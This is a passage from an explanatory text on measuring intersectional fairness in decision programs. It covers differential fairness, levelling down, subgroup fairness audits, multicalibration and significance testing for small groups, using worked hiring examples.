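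They describe this as the more politically conservative of their measures because it counts only the disparity a program adds to what already exists. A program that exactly reproduces decades of exclusion scores zero. Plain ε is instead based on the assumption that groups would have similar outcomes if society had treated them fairly. Anyone unsure how much of an existing gap is unfair can report both numbers.

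Comparing groups is also harder when they apply for different things. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher share of men than women overall, largely because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Foulds and colleagues propose calculating ε within each department and taking the worst value.

They also state a theorem, which Islam and colleagues repeat, that the overall ε can never exceed this worst departmental value. The theorem is false. Its proof divides each term in a sum by a different number, which changes the total. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, both departments have an ε of 0, but the university admits 52 men and 28 women, so its overall ε is ln(52/28), or 0.62. An employer that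 treats applicants equally for each job can likewise have a large ε across the company.

### Training a program to meet the limit

Since ε is a number that can be calculated during training, a developer can build it into the training goal. A program normally learns by adjusting itself to reduce its prediction errors. Foulds and colleagues have it minimise

prediction error + λ × max(0, ε − ε₁)

where ε₁ is the target and λ sets how heavily a breach counts. With ε₁ at 0, the penalty pushes towards equal rates. At 0.223 it enforces the four-fifths limit, and at the ε of the training data it only discourages amplification.

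This kind of training makes small adjustments, but a count of yes-or-no decisions changes in jumps. Foulds and colleagues therefore calculate ε from the program's estimated probabilities, so someone with a 51% chance of a "yes" adds 0.51 to the group's total instead of 1. The table gives ε calculated from these probabilities and from the yes-or-no decisions.

| Dataset and target | Accuracy | ε from probabilities | ε from decisions |
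|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no penalty | 83.9% | 1.646 | 2.115 |
| Adult, target 0.223 | 82.3% | 0.379 | 1.676 |
| Adult, target 0 | 81.1% | 0.428 | 1.602 |
| COMPAS, no penalty | 70.0% | 0.773 | 0.897 |
| COMPAS, target 0.223 | 68.4% | 0.281 | 0.671 |
| COMPAS, target 0 | 68.6% | 0.180 | 0.207 |

The decision-based figures in the last column are much less encouraging than the probability-based figures beside them. On Adult, an ε of 1.602 means that one group was still about five times as likely as another to receive some outcome, even though training had cut the probability-based figure by three-quarters. This can happen because two groups with average probabilities of 45% and 55% can fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. People receive decisions, so the decision-based figure is what matters to them. By that measure, only one of the four penalised programs met the four-fifths limit.

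Accuracy can also understate how much the penalty worsens predictions. Most people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a program can be right most of the time without identifying many high earners. The F1 score combines the share of high earners a program finds with the share of its high-earner predictions that are correct. With the target at 0, F1 fell from 0.602 to 0.470, while accuracy fell by only 2.8 points.

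Islam and colleagues later got stronger results with a revised method. On COMPAS, ε fell from 0.743 to 0.205 with no loss of accuracy. On Adult, it fell from 1.591 to 0.305, while accuracy dropped by 3.6 points. They calculated these figures from probabilities too, so the figures likely overstate the improvement in actual decisions. Islam and colleagues also warn that COMPAS treats a new arrest as proof of a new crime. If police arrest some groups more readily, a program can match those records closely and still be wrong about who reoffends.

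### Worst-case ratios for other metrics

Ghosh and colleagues extend the lowest-to-highest comparison to metrics other than selection rates. They calculate the metric for each combined group and divide the smallest value by the largest. For selection rates, this gives the lowest impact ratio, which is 0.68 in the running example. They also apply this method to equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants only. In their illustration, these rates range from 50% to 94.4%, so the ratio is 0.53.

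For decisions with several outcomes, the measure is the lowest ratio for any outcome. It is presented as a form of equalized odds, but its formula ignores who was qualified. The lowest ratio equals e^(−ε), so the measure is differential fairness on a different scale.

Hiring software often ranks applicants. For rankings, Ghosh and colleagues use a measure called skew, which is a group's share of the top places divided by its share of all applicants. Suppose a program ranks the 400 applicants in the running example, and the top 20 are seven white men, six white women, five Black men and two Black women. Each group makes up a quarter of the pool, so the skews are 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, and the worst-case ratio is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. A second measure gives more weight to places near the top, since recruiters pay most attention to the first few names.

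When a program produces a score, Ghosh and colleagues compare groups' score distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. They report the largest value for any pair of groups, but this scale has no threshold equivalent to the four-fifths rule's 0.8.

All of these figures, including ε, depend only on the two most extreme groups. If the employer in the running example had also selected only 34% of white women and 34% of Black men, ε would still be 0.386, even though three groups would be far behind white men instead of one.

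### How ε can improve while every group loses

ε measures only how groups compare with one another, so a decision maker can reduce it without helping anyone. Suppose the employer in the running example becomes stricter.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 0.386 |
| After | 36% | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.182 |

The lowest ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.83, so the employer now satisfies the four-fifths rule for every combination. It also selects 44 fewer people, four of them Black women. Critics call this levelling down, because it narrows the gap by making the better-off groups worse off, and the worst-off group gains nothing.

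An employer with exactly 180 jobs to fill could not narrow the gap by making every group worse off, since every job it takes from one group goes to another. The problem arises where the total can change, as with loans, exam passes and mistakes. *Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness* gives an example with false positive rates, the share of people whom a program wrongly flags. In one program the rates range from 20% for the best-off group to 40% for the worst-off, and in another from 30% to 45%. The second program is worse for both groups, but the ratio between their rates is 1.5 instead of 2, and ε is 0.41 instead of 0.69.

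*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) explains how a program can become much worse for both the best-off and worst-off groups without anyone noticing. Combining several attributes produces dozens of groups, and most people belong to neither of these two, so the program's overall accuracy may barely change.

### A score that includes the worst-off group

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that combines the gap between groups with how badly the worst-off group does. With performance on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

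score = α × (1 − worst performance) + (1 − α) × relative gap

A lower score is better, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. They suggest 0.75 when errors harm some groups more than others, 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes, as the four-fifths rule does, and 0.5 otherwise. They admit that a developer could abuse the freedom to choose α.

The formula they print for the relative gap is

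(1 − best performance) / (1 − worst performance)

The printed ratio equals 1 when the groups perform equally well and gets smaller as they move apart, so it rewards inequality. Their worked example compares a program that finds 50% of the cases it should in the worst-off group and 60% in the best-off with another that finds 65% and 95%. They write that the ranking of the two programs reverses at an α of 0.81. This is correct only if the relative gap is one minus the printed ratio. The scores in their tables use the printed version, so the group rates in those tables are a better guide.

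Even under the corrected formula, levelling down often goes unpenalized. With selection rates as the measure of performance, the running example scores 0.66α + 0.24(1 − α) before the employer becomes stricter and 0.70α + 0.09(1 − α) afterwards. The stricter employer has the better (lower) score unless α is above about 0.80, which is higher than any value Maheshwari and colleagues recommend. A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum rate for every group, because lowering the best-off group's rate does not help a program meet it.

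To find out how common levelling down is, Maheshwari and colleagues compared four fairness methods with an ordinary program on four datasets. In CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. Labels for sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin divided the people into sixteen groups. The table shows how often each program labelled unsmiling people as smiling.

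| Method | False positives, best-off group | False positives, worst-off group | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 0.38 |

FairGrad, which gives extra weight during training to groups that are doing badly, raised the error rates of both groups while slightly improving ε. The improvement in ε was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but the increase in the best-off group's errors was well beyond that variation. The adversarial method, which trains the program against a second one that tries to guess people's attributes, reduced errors for both groups.

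Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if either the best-off or the worst-off group does worse than under the ordinary program. That includes INLP, which strips information about the attributes from the data, even though on CelebA it helped the worst-off group and made the best-off group only slightly worse off, which most people would call a reasonable trade.

Their full results cover two kinds of error on each dataset, giving 32 comparisons with the ordinary program. Going by the average rates, both the best-off and the worst-off groups did worse in ten comparisons, and ε rose in eight of those and fell in two. Both groups did better in another eight comparisons. A program can therefore score better on differential fairness while harming both groups, but in this benchmark such programs usually scored worse. The results are also more favorable to the fairness methods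 than Maheshwari and colleagues' own conclusion that none improved on a simple baseline.

The methods helped less as the number of attributes grew. With one attribute on CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's result by 26 percentage points over the ordinary program. With four attributes, only the adversarial method improved it, by three points. Each additional attribute leaves fewer examples of each group to learn from.

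*Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness* proposes to make up for the shortage of data on small groups by generating examples from larger ones. For Black women, a program would combine data on women with data on Black people. The paper reports fairer results without harm to the worst-off group. But the method relies on the assumption that Black women resemble a mixture of the two larger groups, and Crenshaw argued that they may not.

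### Whether relative standing matters in itself

Philosophers used the levelling-down objection against egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself, long before anyone applied it to software. If inequality is bad in itself, a change that only takes something from the better-off is an improvement in one respect, even though it benefits nobody, and critics find that absurd. Temkin, an egalitarian, traces the objection's name to a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit.

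One reply is that an improvement in one respect need not be an improvement overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that the objection is aimed at people who value only equality, but most egalitarians also value what they want people to share equally. They can say that the stricter employer treated its applicants more equally but still did the wrong thing. Gustafsson nevertheless argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection leaves inequality very little weight against other considerations.

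O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, holds that egalitarians must first explain the different ways inequality can be bad. In hiring, one answer is that a lasting gap in selection rates leads colleagues and employers to see Black women as second-rate. That harm depends on how Black women fare relative to others, so raising everyone's selection rate would not remove it.

Relative standing can also determine how much people get. *Priority and Position* discusses an argument about positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. Education is partly positional, because a degree is worth less in the job market when more applicants have one. A place on a shortlist is positional too. Suppose the employer in the running example is selecting people for interviews, and then fills 20 jobs by drawing at random from those it interviewed. Before the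 employer became stricter, 34 of the 180 people on the shortlist were Black women, who could expect 3.8 of the jobs. Afterwards, they are 30 of 136 and can expect 4.4 of the jobs, even though fewer of them get interviews.

The argument fails for goods that are not positional. If a medical program misses tumours in 10% of white men and 30% of Black women, raising the men's rate to 30% would reduce ε to zero without helping any patient. A fall in ε is therefore better evidence of progress where people compete for the outcome than where they do not. In either case, each group's rate shows who gained or lost.

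### Measures that do not need a list of groups

Differential fairness can use age only after someone has divided it into bands, and moving the boundaries can change the result. Several measures from 2025 work with age as a number. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, extend a measure called GeDI, short for generalized disparate impact. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) had introduced it for a single attribute. The new version is

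GeDI = the largest value, over functions f, of cov(f(attributes), outcome) / sd(f(attributes))

The function f turns all of a person's protected attributes into one number. The covariance, cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and sd is the standard deviation. To search for the f that follows the outcome most closely, a computer adjusts a neural network, which is a flexible formula, by trial. If the outcome is unrelated to the attributes, GeDI is 0. A limit on GeDI for several attributes also limits it for any subset of them, because f can leave some out.

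For a few categories, the best f gives each group its own selection rate, and GeDI becomes the standard deviation of those rates across all applicants. In the running example it is 0.064 for the combinations and 0.04 for sex alone. A weakness is that small groups have little effect on a standard deviation. In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, the employer selected none of the 20 Black women and at least 38% of every other group, yet GeDI is 0.063, almost the same as for the combinations in the running example. A group with no selections makes ε infinite, so researchers usually smooth the counts before calculating it. Giuliani and Lombardi criticise subgroup fairness, an older metric, for neglecting small groups by weighting each gap by group size, but their own measure also gives small groups little weight.

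They tested GeDI by training programs to reduce different measures to 20% of their level in the original data, then checking the programs on people not in the training data.

| Dataset | ε remaining after training on differential fairness | ε remaining after training on GeDI |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 50% | 34% |
| Law school admissions | 25% | 19% |
| Adult | 34% | 26% |

Programs trained on GeDI did better on differential fairness than programs trained on differential fairness. This may be partly because the GeDI target was stricter, since the GeDI programs also made larger prediction errors on all three datasets. They took roughly two to three times as long to train. Giuliani and Lombardi used a reduced version of differential fairness that counts only the favourable outcome, so the comparison does not cover gaps in rejection rates.

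*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) takes a similar approach using distance covariance, a statistic that can detect any dependence between quantities, linear or nonlinear. The method handles numerical outputs, such as insurance prices and hiring scores, and any mix of categorical and numerical attributes. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) also measures fairness in programs that predict a number. An employer can convert ε back into an impact ratio and compare it with 0.8, but can't do this with GeDI or distance covariance.

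## Subgroup fairness: auditing many overlapping groups, weighted by size

To calculate ε, an auditor needs a selection rate for every combined group. With many attributes there are too many groups to list, and most have few members or none. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) instead chooses a type of rule for describing groups and requires fairness for every group that such a rule can describe. Each group counts in proportion to its size. The resulting metric, subgroup fairness, works well when there are many groups but poorly for small groups.

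The paper also introduced the term "fairness gerrymandering". In politics, gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts so that one party wins a larger share of the seats than of the votes. A selection process is gerrymandered in this sense when it has equal rates by sex and by race but very different rates for combined groups, as in the earlier examples of exact parity. A program trained to be accurate while keeping the rates equal by sex and by race can produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it.

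### Groups that a rule can describe

A program that makes mistakes cannot be fair to every conceivable group, because the people it wrongly rejects are themselves a group with a selection rate of zero. Nobody could have identified that group beforehand, so Kearns and colleagues count only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from the protected attributes. They consider two main types of rule.

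A conjunction fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open. For example, "Black women" fixes race and gender but leaves age open. According to a 2017 ProPublica investigation, Facebook's hate-speech policy defined groups this way and protected Black women because race and gender were both protected attributes.

A linear threshold rule gives each attribute points and puts everyone who reaches a certain total in the group. For example, if being a woman, being Black and being over forty are each worth one point, a group that requires at least two points includes all Black women and all Black men over forty. These rules can use age or income as a number, without dividing it into bands first.

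The choice of rule limits what an audit can find. Both types of rule can describe Black women and white men separately, but neither can describe them together as one group.

### The metric and what it counts

A decision process satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ (the Greek letter gamma) if, for every group g that the rules can describe,

P(g) × |P(selected) − P(selected | g)| ≤ γ

The first factor is the group's share of the population. The second is the absolute difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, which is 45% in the running example.

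| Group | Share of applicants | Selection rate | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.25 | 34% | 0.11 | 0.0275 |
| White men | 0.25 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| White women | 0.25 | 48% | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
| Black men | 0.25 | 48% | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
| Women | 0.50 | 41% | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Black applicants | 0.50 | 41% | 0.04 | 0.0200 |

Black women have the highest score, so the employer satisfies the condition only if γ is at least 0.0275. The score is the number of missing (or surplus) selections in a group as a share of all applicants. At the overall rate, the employer would have selected 45 Black women, but it selected 34. The shortfall of 11 is 2.75% of the 400 applicants.

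If Black women were only 2% of the applicants and the gap were still 11 points, the score would be 0.02 × 0.11, or 0.0022. In a pool of 400, that is a shortfall of less than one selection.

A group and everyone outside it always have the same score because, once weighted by size, one side's shortfall from the overall rate equals the other side's surplus. The 300 applicants who are not Black women have a selection rate of 48.7%, which is 3.67 points above the overall rate. They make up 75% of applicants, so their score is 0.75 × 0.0367 = 0.0275, the same as for Black women.

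Size weighting can also cancel out the extra disadvantage of a combined group. In the earlier additive example, the overall rate is 42%. Women are four points below it and Black women are eight points below it, but there are half as many Black women as women overall, so both groups score 0.02. When the auditor goes from single groups to combinations, the lowest impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.68, but the subgroup fairness score doesn't change.

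The score measures the size of a shortfall but not its cause. In simulated loan decisions, Kanubala and Valera found that subgroup fairness, like differential fairness, responded more strongly when separate penalties for gender and race added up than when the two attributes had only a joint effect.

A second version of the metric uses the false positive rate instead of the selection rate. It weights each group by the share of the population who are in the group and should have received a negative answer, rather than by the group's full share of the population. Most of the experiments use this version.

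### The audit as a search

With five two-valued attributes, an auditor can check all 243 groups, but checking every group is impractical when there are dozens of attributes or numerical ones. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst group is equivalent to predicting each decision from the protected attributes alone.

Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 applicants, including 30 of 100 Black women. Someone who knows nothing about the applicants can guess half the decisions correctly. Someone who guesses "rejected" for every Black woman and "selected" for everyone else is right about 70 Black women and 170 others, or 60% of applicants. Black women's score is their share of applicants (0.25) times the gap between their selection rate and the overall rate (0.20), or 0.05. The improvement over chance is 0.10, twice the score. When the overall rate is 50%, this relationship holds for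 any group with a below-average rate, so the rule of this form that best predicts the decisions also identifies the below-average group with the highest score.

Computer scientists call this prediction problem agnostic learning. The goal is to find a rule that does nearly as well as the best one of its type, when even the best makes mistakes. "Weak" agnostic learning requires only a rule somewhat better than chance. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can solve every case of even this weaker version, for either conjunctions or linear threshold rules, in time that grows only moderately with the number of attributes.

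But the equivalence also helps in practice, because ordinary learning methods often work well on real data despite such results, and an auditor can use them to look for unfair groups. The auditor needs only the protected attributes and the decisions, so a credit-scoring company wouldn't have to reveal its other data, or even what kinds of data it used.

In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) studied a case that ought to be easy, in which every attribute is a number that follows a bell curve and every rule cuts the population through its centre. They proved that, with enough attributes, no fast method can guarantee finding a group with even 1% of the worst group's score. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers rely on, is as hard as they believe. Each group in this setting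 contains exactly half the population, so leaving out small groups would not make the search easier.

These results concern guarantees for the worst possible data as the number of attributes grows. An employer checking only sex, race and age band can still list every group. For audits between these two cases, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses software that searches systematically for the best solution to a problem with yes-or-no choices. If the search finishes, it has found the worst group in the data. The search can take exponentially long, though such software has been getting about 22% faster each year, excluding hardware improvements.

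They search conjunctions, because an auditor can understand "Black women over forty" more easily than a points total. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) makes the same complaint about the original algorithms, which Kearns and colleagues designed for linear threshold rules and tested on them. That paper measures how much a group's share of one population differs from its share of another. Němeček and colleagues proved that, if the two populations are the people selected and the people rejected, this measure picks out the same worst group as subgroup fairness:

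difference in shares = subgroup fairness score / (share selected × share rejected)

In the running example, Black women are 34 of the 180 people selected (18.9%) and 66 of the 220 rejected (30%). The difference is 11.1 percentage points, which equals 0.0275 / (0.45 × 0.55).

### Training a program against an auditor

An audit finds unfair groups in a finished program. To train a fair one, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two procedures, a Learner and an Auditor:

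1. The Learner finds the most accurate program it can.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation, judging by the average of all the Learner's programs so far.
3. If the violation exceeds γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for that group.
4. The Learner finds a new program that balances accuracy against the penalties so far, and the Auditor searches again.

If both players could solve their problems perfectly, one version of the game would get close to the most accurate fair solution in a reasonable number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues ran a simpler version, which is certain to get there only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and used linear regression for both players.

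The final system keeps the whole collection of programs and picks one at random to decide each case. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which an employer might struggle to explain.

They first tested the method on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities from the 1990s. The program predicted whether a community had a high rate of violent crime, and the 18 protected attributes were mostly figures on its racial make-up. The results ranged from an error rate of 12% with unfairness of 0.025 to an error rate of 21% with no unfairness. Always guessing "not high" also produces no unfairness and has an error rate of 30%, so removing all the unfairness halved the program's improvement over guessing.

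In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended the test to four datasets. They also trained programs to equalise false positive rates on each attribute separately, to see whether that would be enough to achieve subgroup fairness.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error from guessing | Was separate training enough? |
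|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | 30% | No |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | 49% | Almost |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | 47% | No |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3 | 50% | No |

On Communities and Crime, most of the reduction in unfairness required a fairly small increase in error. Unfairness fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose communities without high crime make up a tenth of the data, that means a gap in false positive rates of under five percentage points instead of 26. On Student, the game removed all the unfairness and added about two points of error. Separate training added more than three points and never got unfairness below 0.002.

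The game did not always converge. On the Adult dataset, it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, although it had produced some useful programs by then.

Because the Auditor relies on a shortcut, it may miss the worst group and make a program look fairer than it is. Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime by reducing the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and measuring 400 groups directly. At first, the program wrongly labelled whiter communities as violent more often than others. By the seventh round it was doing this to communities with more Black residents, and by the thirteenth to whiter ones again. These swings shrank over time, and after 1,301 rounds the largest violation had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. The shortcut worked with two attributes, but this doesn't show that it works with 18.

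All these results come from the data used to train the programs, so they don't show whether the programs would stay fair on new cases. The most detailed results also concern towns, not people. The experiments give stronger evidence that separate training can leave combined groups unprotected than that the game would produce a fair hiring program.

Němeček and colleagues run their exact search during training. Each time the solver finds a candidate program, the search identifies that program's worst group. If that group breaks the limit, they add a constraint that enforces the limit for it from then on. Fewer than ten such constraints were often enough, even though the number of possible groups was exponential.

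### The best program for overlapping groups

Yang and colleagues concluded that the most accurate program that treats overlapping groups fairly makes a separate adjustment for each combined group, even if the fairness requirement covers only single-attribute groups.

In a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to different cut-offs for different groups. Suppose the program normally accepts people whose predicted chance of success is above 50%, and must lower that cut-off by four points for women and five for Black applicants to meet the requirement. A Black woman belongs to both groups, so the reductions add up and her cut-off is 41%. Adding the two reductions cannot correct a disadvantage specific to Black women unless the requirement also includes Black women as a group. An employer that set cut-offs this way would be treating applicants differently because of race and sex, which is disparate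 treatment.

They also proved that fairness for every combined group implies fairness for the larger groups, as with differential fairness. Their proof covers any measure on which a mixture of two groups never does worse than the worse of the two.

In their tests, their algorithms were roughly as accurate and fair as the one from Kearns and colleagues. They describe their own as 10 to 100 times faster. That is right for two of the datasets, where the faster of their two algorithms took 13 and 18 seconds, compared with about 820 and 1,670. On Adult it took 700 seconds compared with 2,214, only about three times as fast.

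### Multicalibration: the counterpart for predicted probabilities

Many programs produce a probability and leave the decision to someone else. A program is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, if it gives a group of people a 30% chance of repaying a loan, about 30% of them repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently extended calibration to large collections of overlapping groups.

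Calibration for a few large groups is weak protection. If a community has a low repayment rate on average, a lender's program can predict that average for every member and still be perfectly calibrated for the community. The members who would have repaid then lose their chance of a loan. Calibration can also hide differences between combined groups. Suppose a program predicts a 50% chance of success for all 400 applicants in a pool like the running example, but the true rates are 40% for white men and Black women and 60% for white women and Black men. The prediction is exactly right on average for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, but ten percentage points off for every combined group.

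Multicalibration requires that, for every group S in a chosen collection and every predicted value v,

|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. (The full definition lets a small fraction of each group escape the condition.) The collection contains every group above a minimum size that a rule of the chosen type can pick out from the data. The rule may use any information the program has, not only protected attributes. If a simple rule can identify the members of the community who are likely to repay, the lender's program must give them accurate predictions.

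The training method starts from any set of predictions. It looks for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are wrong on average, shifts them towards the truth, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. Finding such a group is again as hard as weak agnostic learning. Adding more groups requires little extra data, but protecting smaller ones requires a lot. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formula, halving the minimum group size multiplies the number of examples needed by about 2.8.

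Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the truth. The method can turn any existing program into a multicalibrated one while raising its average squared error by less than 6α. Subgroup fairness has no such guarantee, and it raised the error rate on the Communities and Crime dataset.

However, multicalibration does not equalise selection rates. Suppose 50% of white men and 40% of Black women would succeed in a job, and the data cannot show who within either group is more likely to succeed. Predictions of 50% for every white man and 40% for every Black woman are then perfectly multicalibrated. An employer that selects everyone with a prediction above 45% takes all the white men and none of the Black women.

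Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather forecast to defend unequal rates. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was as accurate as it could be, since nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny, but the rainy city's mayor could still complain that its sunny days had a much gloomier forecast than the other city's. Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalise the groups would only mislead them.

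This defence depends on the outcome being a fair thing to predict. A supervisor's performance rating, unlike rain, may be biased. If supervisors rate Black women unfairly low, a program that predicts ratings accurately for every group will reproduce that bias. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address only discrimination that arises while a program learns, not unfairness in the data, and they accept that past injustice can sometimes justify a correction.

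*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of examples multicalibration needs, and *MCGrad* (2025) presents a version meant for web-scale data. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) reports experiments in which the method quickly improved on the original predictions once it had reliable estimates of their errors. When the estimates were noisy, it could correct predictions even when their real error was slight.

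Some of this work has also changed the definition. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the error is an average over the whole population. For a yes-or-no group, the main version comes to

sum over v of |average over everyone of (1 if in the group with prediction v, otherwise 0) × (v − outcome)|

For the Black women whose predictions were ten points too high, and who make up 25% of the population, this is 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025. If they were 2% of the population, it would be 0.002. The original definition excludes groups below a minimum size and applies the same tolerance to all the others, while this one weights each group's error by its size, as subgroup fairness does.

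### Should small groups count for less?

Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting on statistical grounds. An auditor working from a sample has to ignore very small groups and tolerate small gaps, and γ allows for both. A sample of moderate size then gives reliable scores for all groups at once. With d two-valued attributes, the number of people needed grows in proportion to d, even though the number of groups triples with each added attribute. Yang and colleagues found that without the weighting, the reliability of the results depends on the size of the smallest group. They accept the weighting as a remedy, "at the cost of some fairness".

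In a very small group, even total exclusion may be due to chance. If an employer selects 45% of applicants overall, chance alone would lead it to reject all five members of a five-person group 5% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the rejection rate must be at each group size for a test to detect a disparity. Differential fairness, the unweighted alternative, smooths the counts in nearly empty groups, but Němeček and colleagues point out that with many attributes the result depends on how much smoothing the auditor chooses.

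Foulds and colleagues object that weighting groups by size gives minorities less consideration. They varied the size of a minority group in an example and found that a rather extreme disparity counted as more acceptable under subgroup fairness when the group was small. Maheshwari and colleagues add that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones. They extend the criticism to multicalibration, though the criticism fits the newer, averaged definition of multicalibration better than the original.

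In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, the employer selected none of the 20 Black women. Black women and white men were each eight selections short, so both groups score 0.008. Under subgroup fairness, the complete exclusion of Black women therefore counts as no worse than a shortfall of 1.3 percentage points for white men. Both count as less than a third as serious as the gap in the running example.

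A group selected less often than average can also score no more than its share of applicants times the overall selection rate, which is its score if none of its members are selected. With an overall rate of 45% and γ at 0.01, an employer could reject every member of any group that makes up no more than 2.2% of applicants and still pass. The 2% limits in the 1979 federal guidance and New York's audit rule have a similar effect, but New York's auditors must still report any group they exclude, while someone reading a subgroup fairness score may not learn that the group exists.

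The statistical defence is incomplete, because the reliability of a group's selection rate depends on how many members the group has, while its weight depends on their share of the population. Suppose 2% of a pool of 20,000 applicants are Black women, which is 400 people, four times as many as in the running example. If the employer selects 34% of them and 45% of applicants overall, it selects 136 Black women instead of 180. Chance would produce a shortfall that large less than once in 100,000 times, yet their score is still 0.0022. In a pool of 40, ten Black women would get the full weight of 0.25, even though a rate based on ten people is very unreliable.

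A better argument for the weighting is that it measures total harm. Forty-four missing selections among 20,000 applicants are a smaller share than 11 among 400, but they affect more people, so someone who wants to reduce total unfair rejections may reasonably start with the larger groups. But each Black woman faces the same odds in both pools, and in *Teal* the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects individuals. Němeček and colleagues, who use the metric, concede that neglecting small groups makes their approach inadequate for dealing with intersectional bias, but write that checking every group with enough data is still worthwhile.

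*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes weighting gaps by the strength of the evidence instead of by group size. Its metric counts only the part of each gap that chance can't plausibly explain, then averages these parts, giving every group equal weight. With a 95% margin of error, Black women in the running example are at least 3.8 points behind everyone else, so 3.8 points count. In the pool of 20,000, the same calculation gives 6.5 points, so the group with the smaller share now has the higher score.

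The paper also uses this idea in training, with penalties that depend mainly on how well the data support each gap. In tests on three benchmark datasets and some purpose-built variants, the method balanced fairness and accuracy better than its competitors when many groups were small, and it preserved accuracy when no gap was well supported. A group too small for any gap to stand out from chance still scores zero.

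## Measuring groups with few members

When a group has only a few members, even a large gap in selection rates may be due to chance. Each attribute an auditor adds makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2^10, or 1,024, groups if each group is defined by all ten. If the auditor can also leave attributes unspecified, there are 3^10 − 1, or 59,048, groups, not counting the one that contains everybody.

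If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly across the 1,024 full combinations, each would have about ten members. Real populations are much less even. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) counted the people in each group in the Adult census data.

| Attributes | Median group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
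| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

### Testing the gap in the running example

The employer in the running example selects 50% of white men and 34% of Black women. A standard test divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = gap / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the two groups' joint selection rate (42%) and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. If the groups really had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

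| People in each group | z | p-value | p-value after correcting for six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.62 | 0.105 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 3.24 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

With 100 people in each group, the gap is significant at the 5% level. With 50, it isn't.

The last column corrects for the auditor having picked the largest gap among the six pairs that four groups make. Even if all four groups had the same chance of selection, at least one pair would exceed the 1.96 threshold for z about 20% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to 2.64. The gap is then no longer significant with 100 people per group, and would need about 133 per group to be significant.

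The Bonferroni correction's guarantee against false alarms holds even for overlapping groups, though the correction may then be stricter than necessary. Himmelreich and colleagues nonetheless recommend it only for groups whose memberships are independent.

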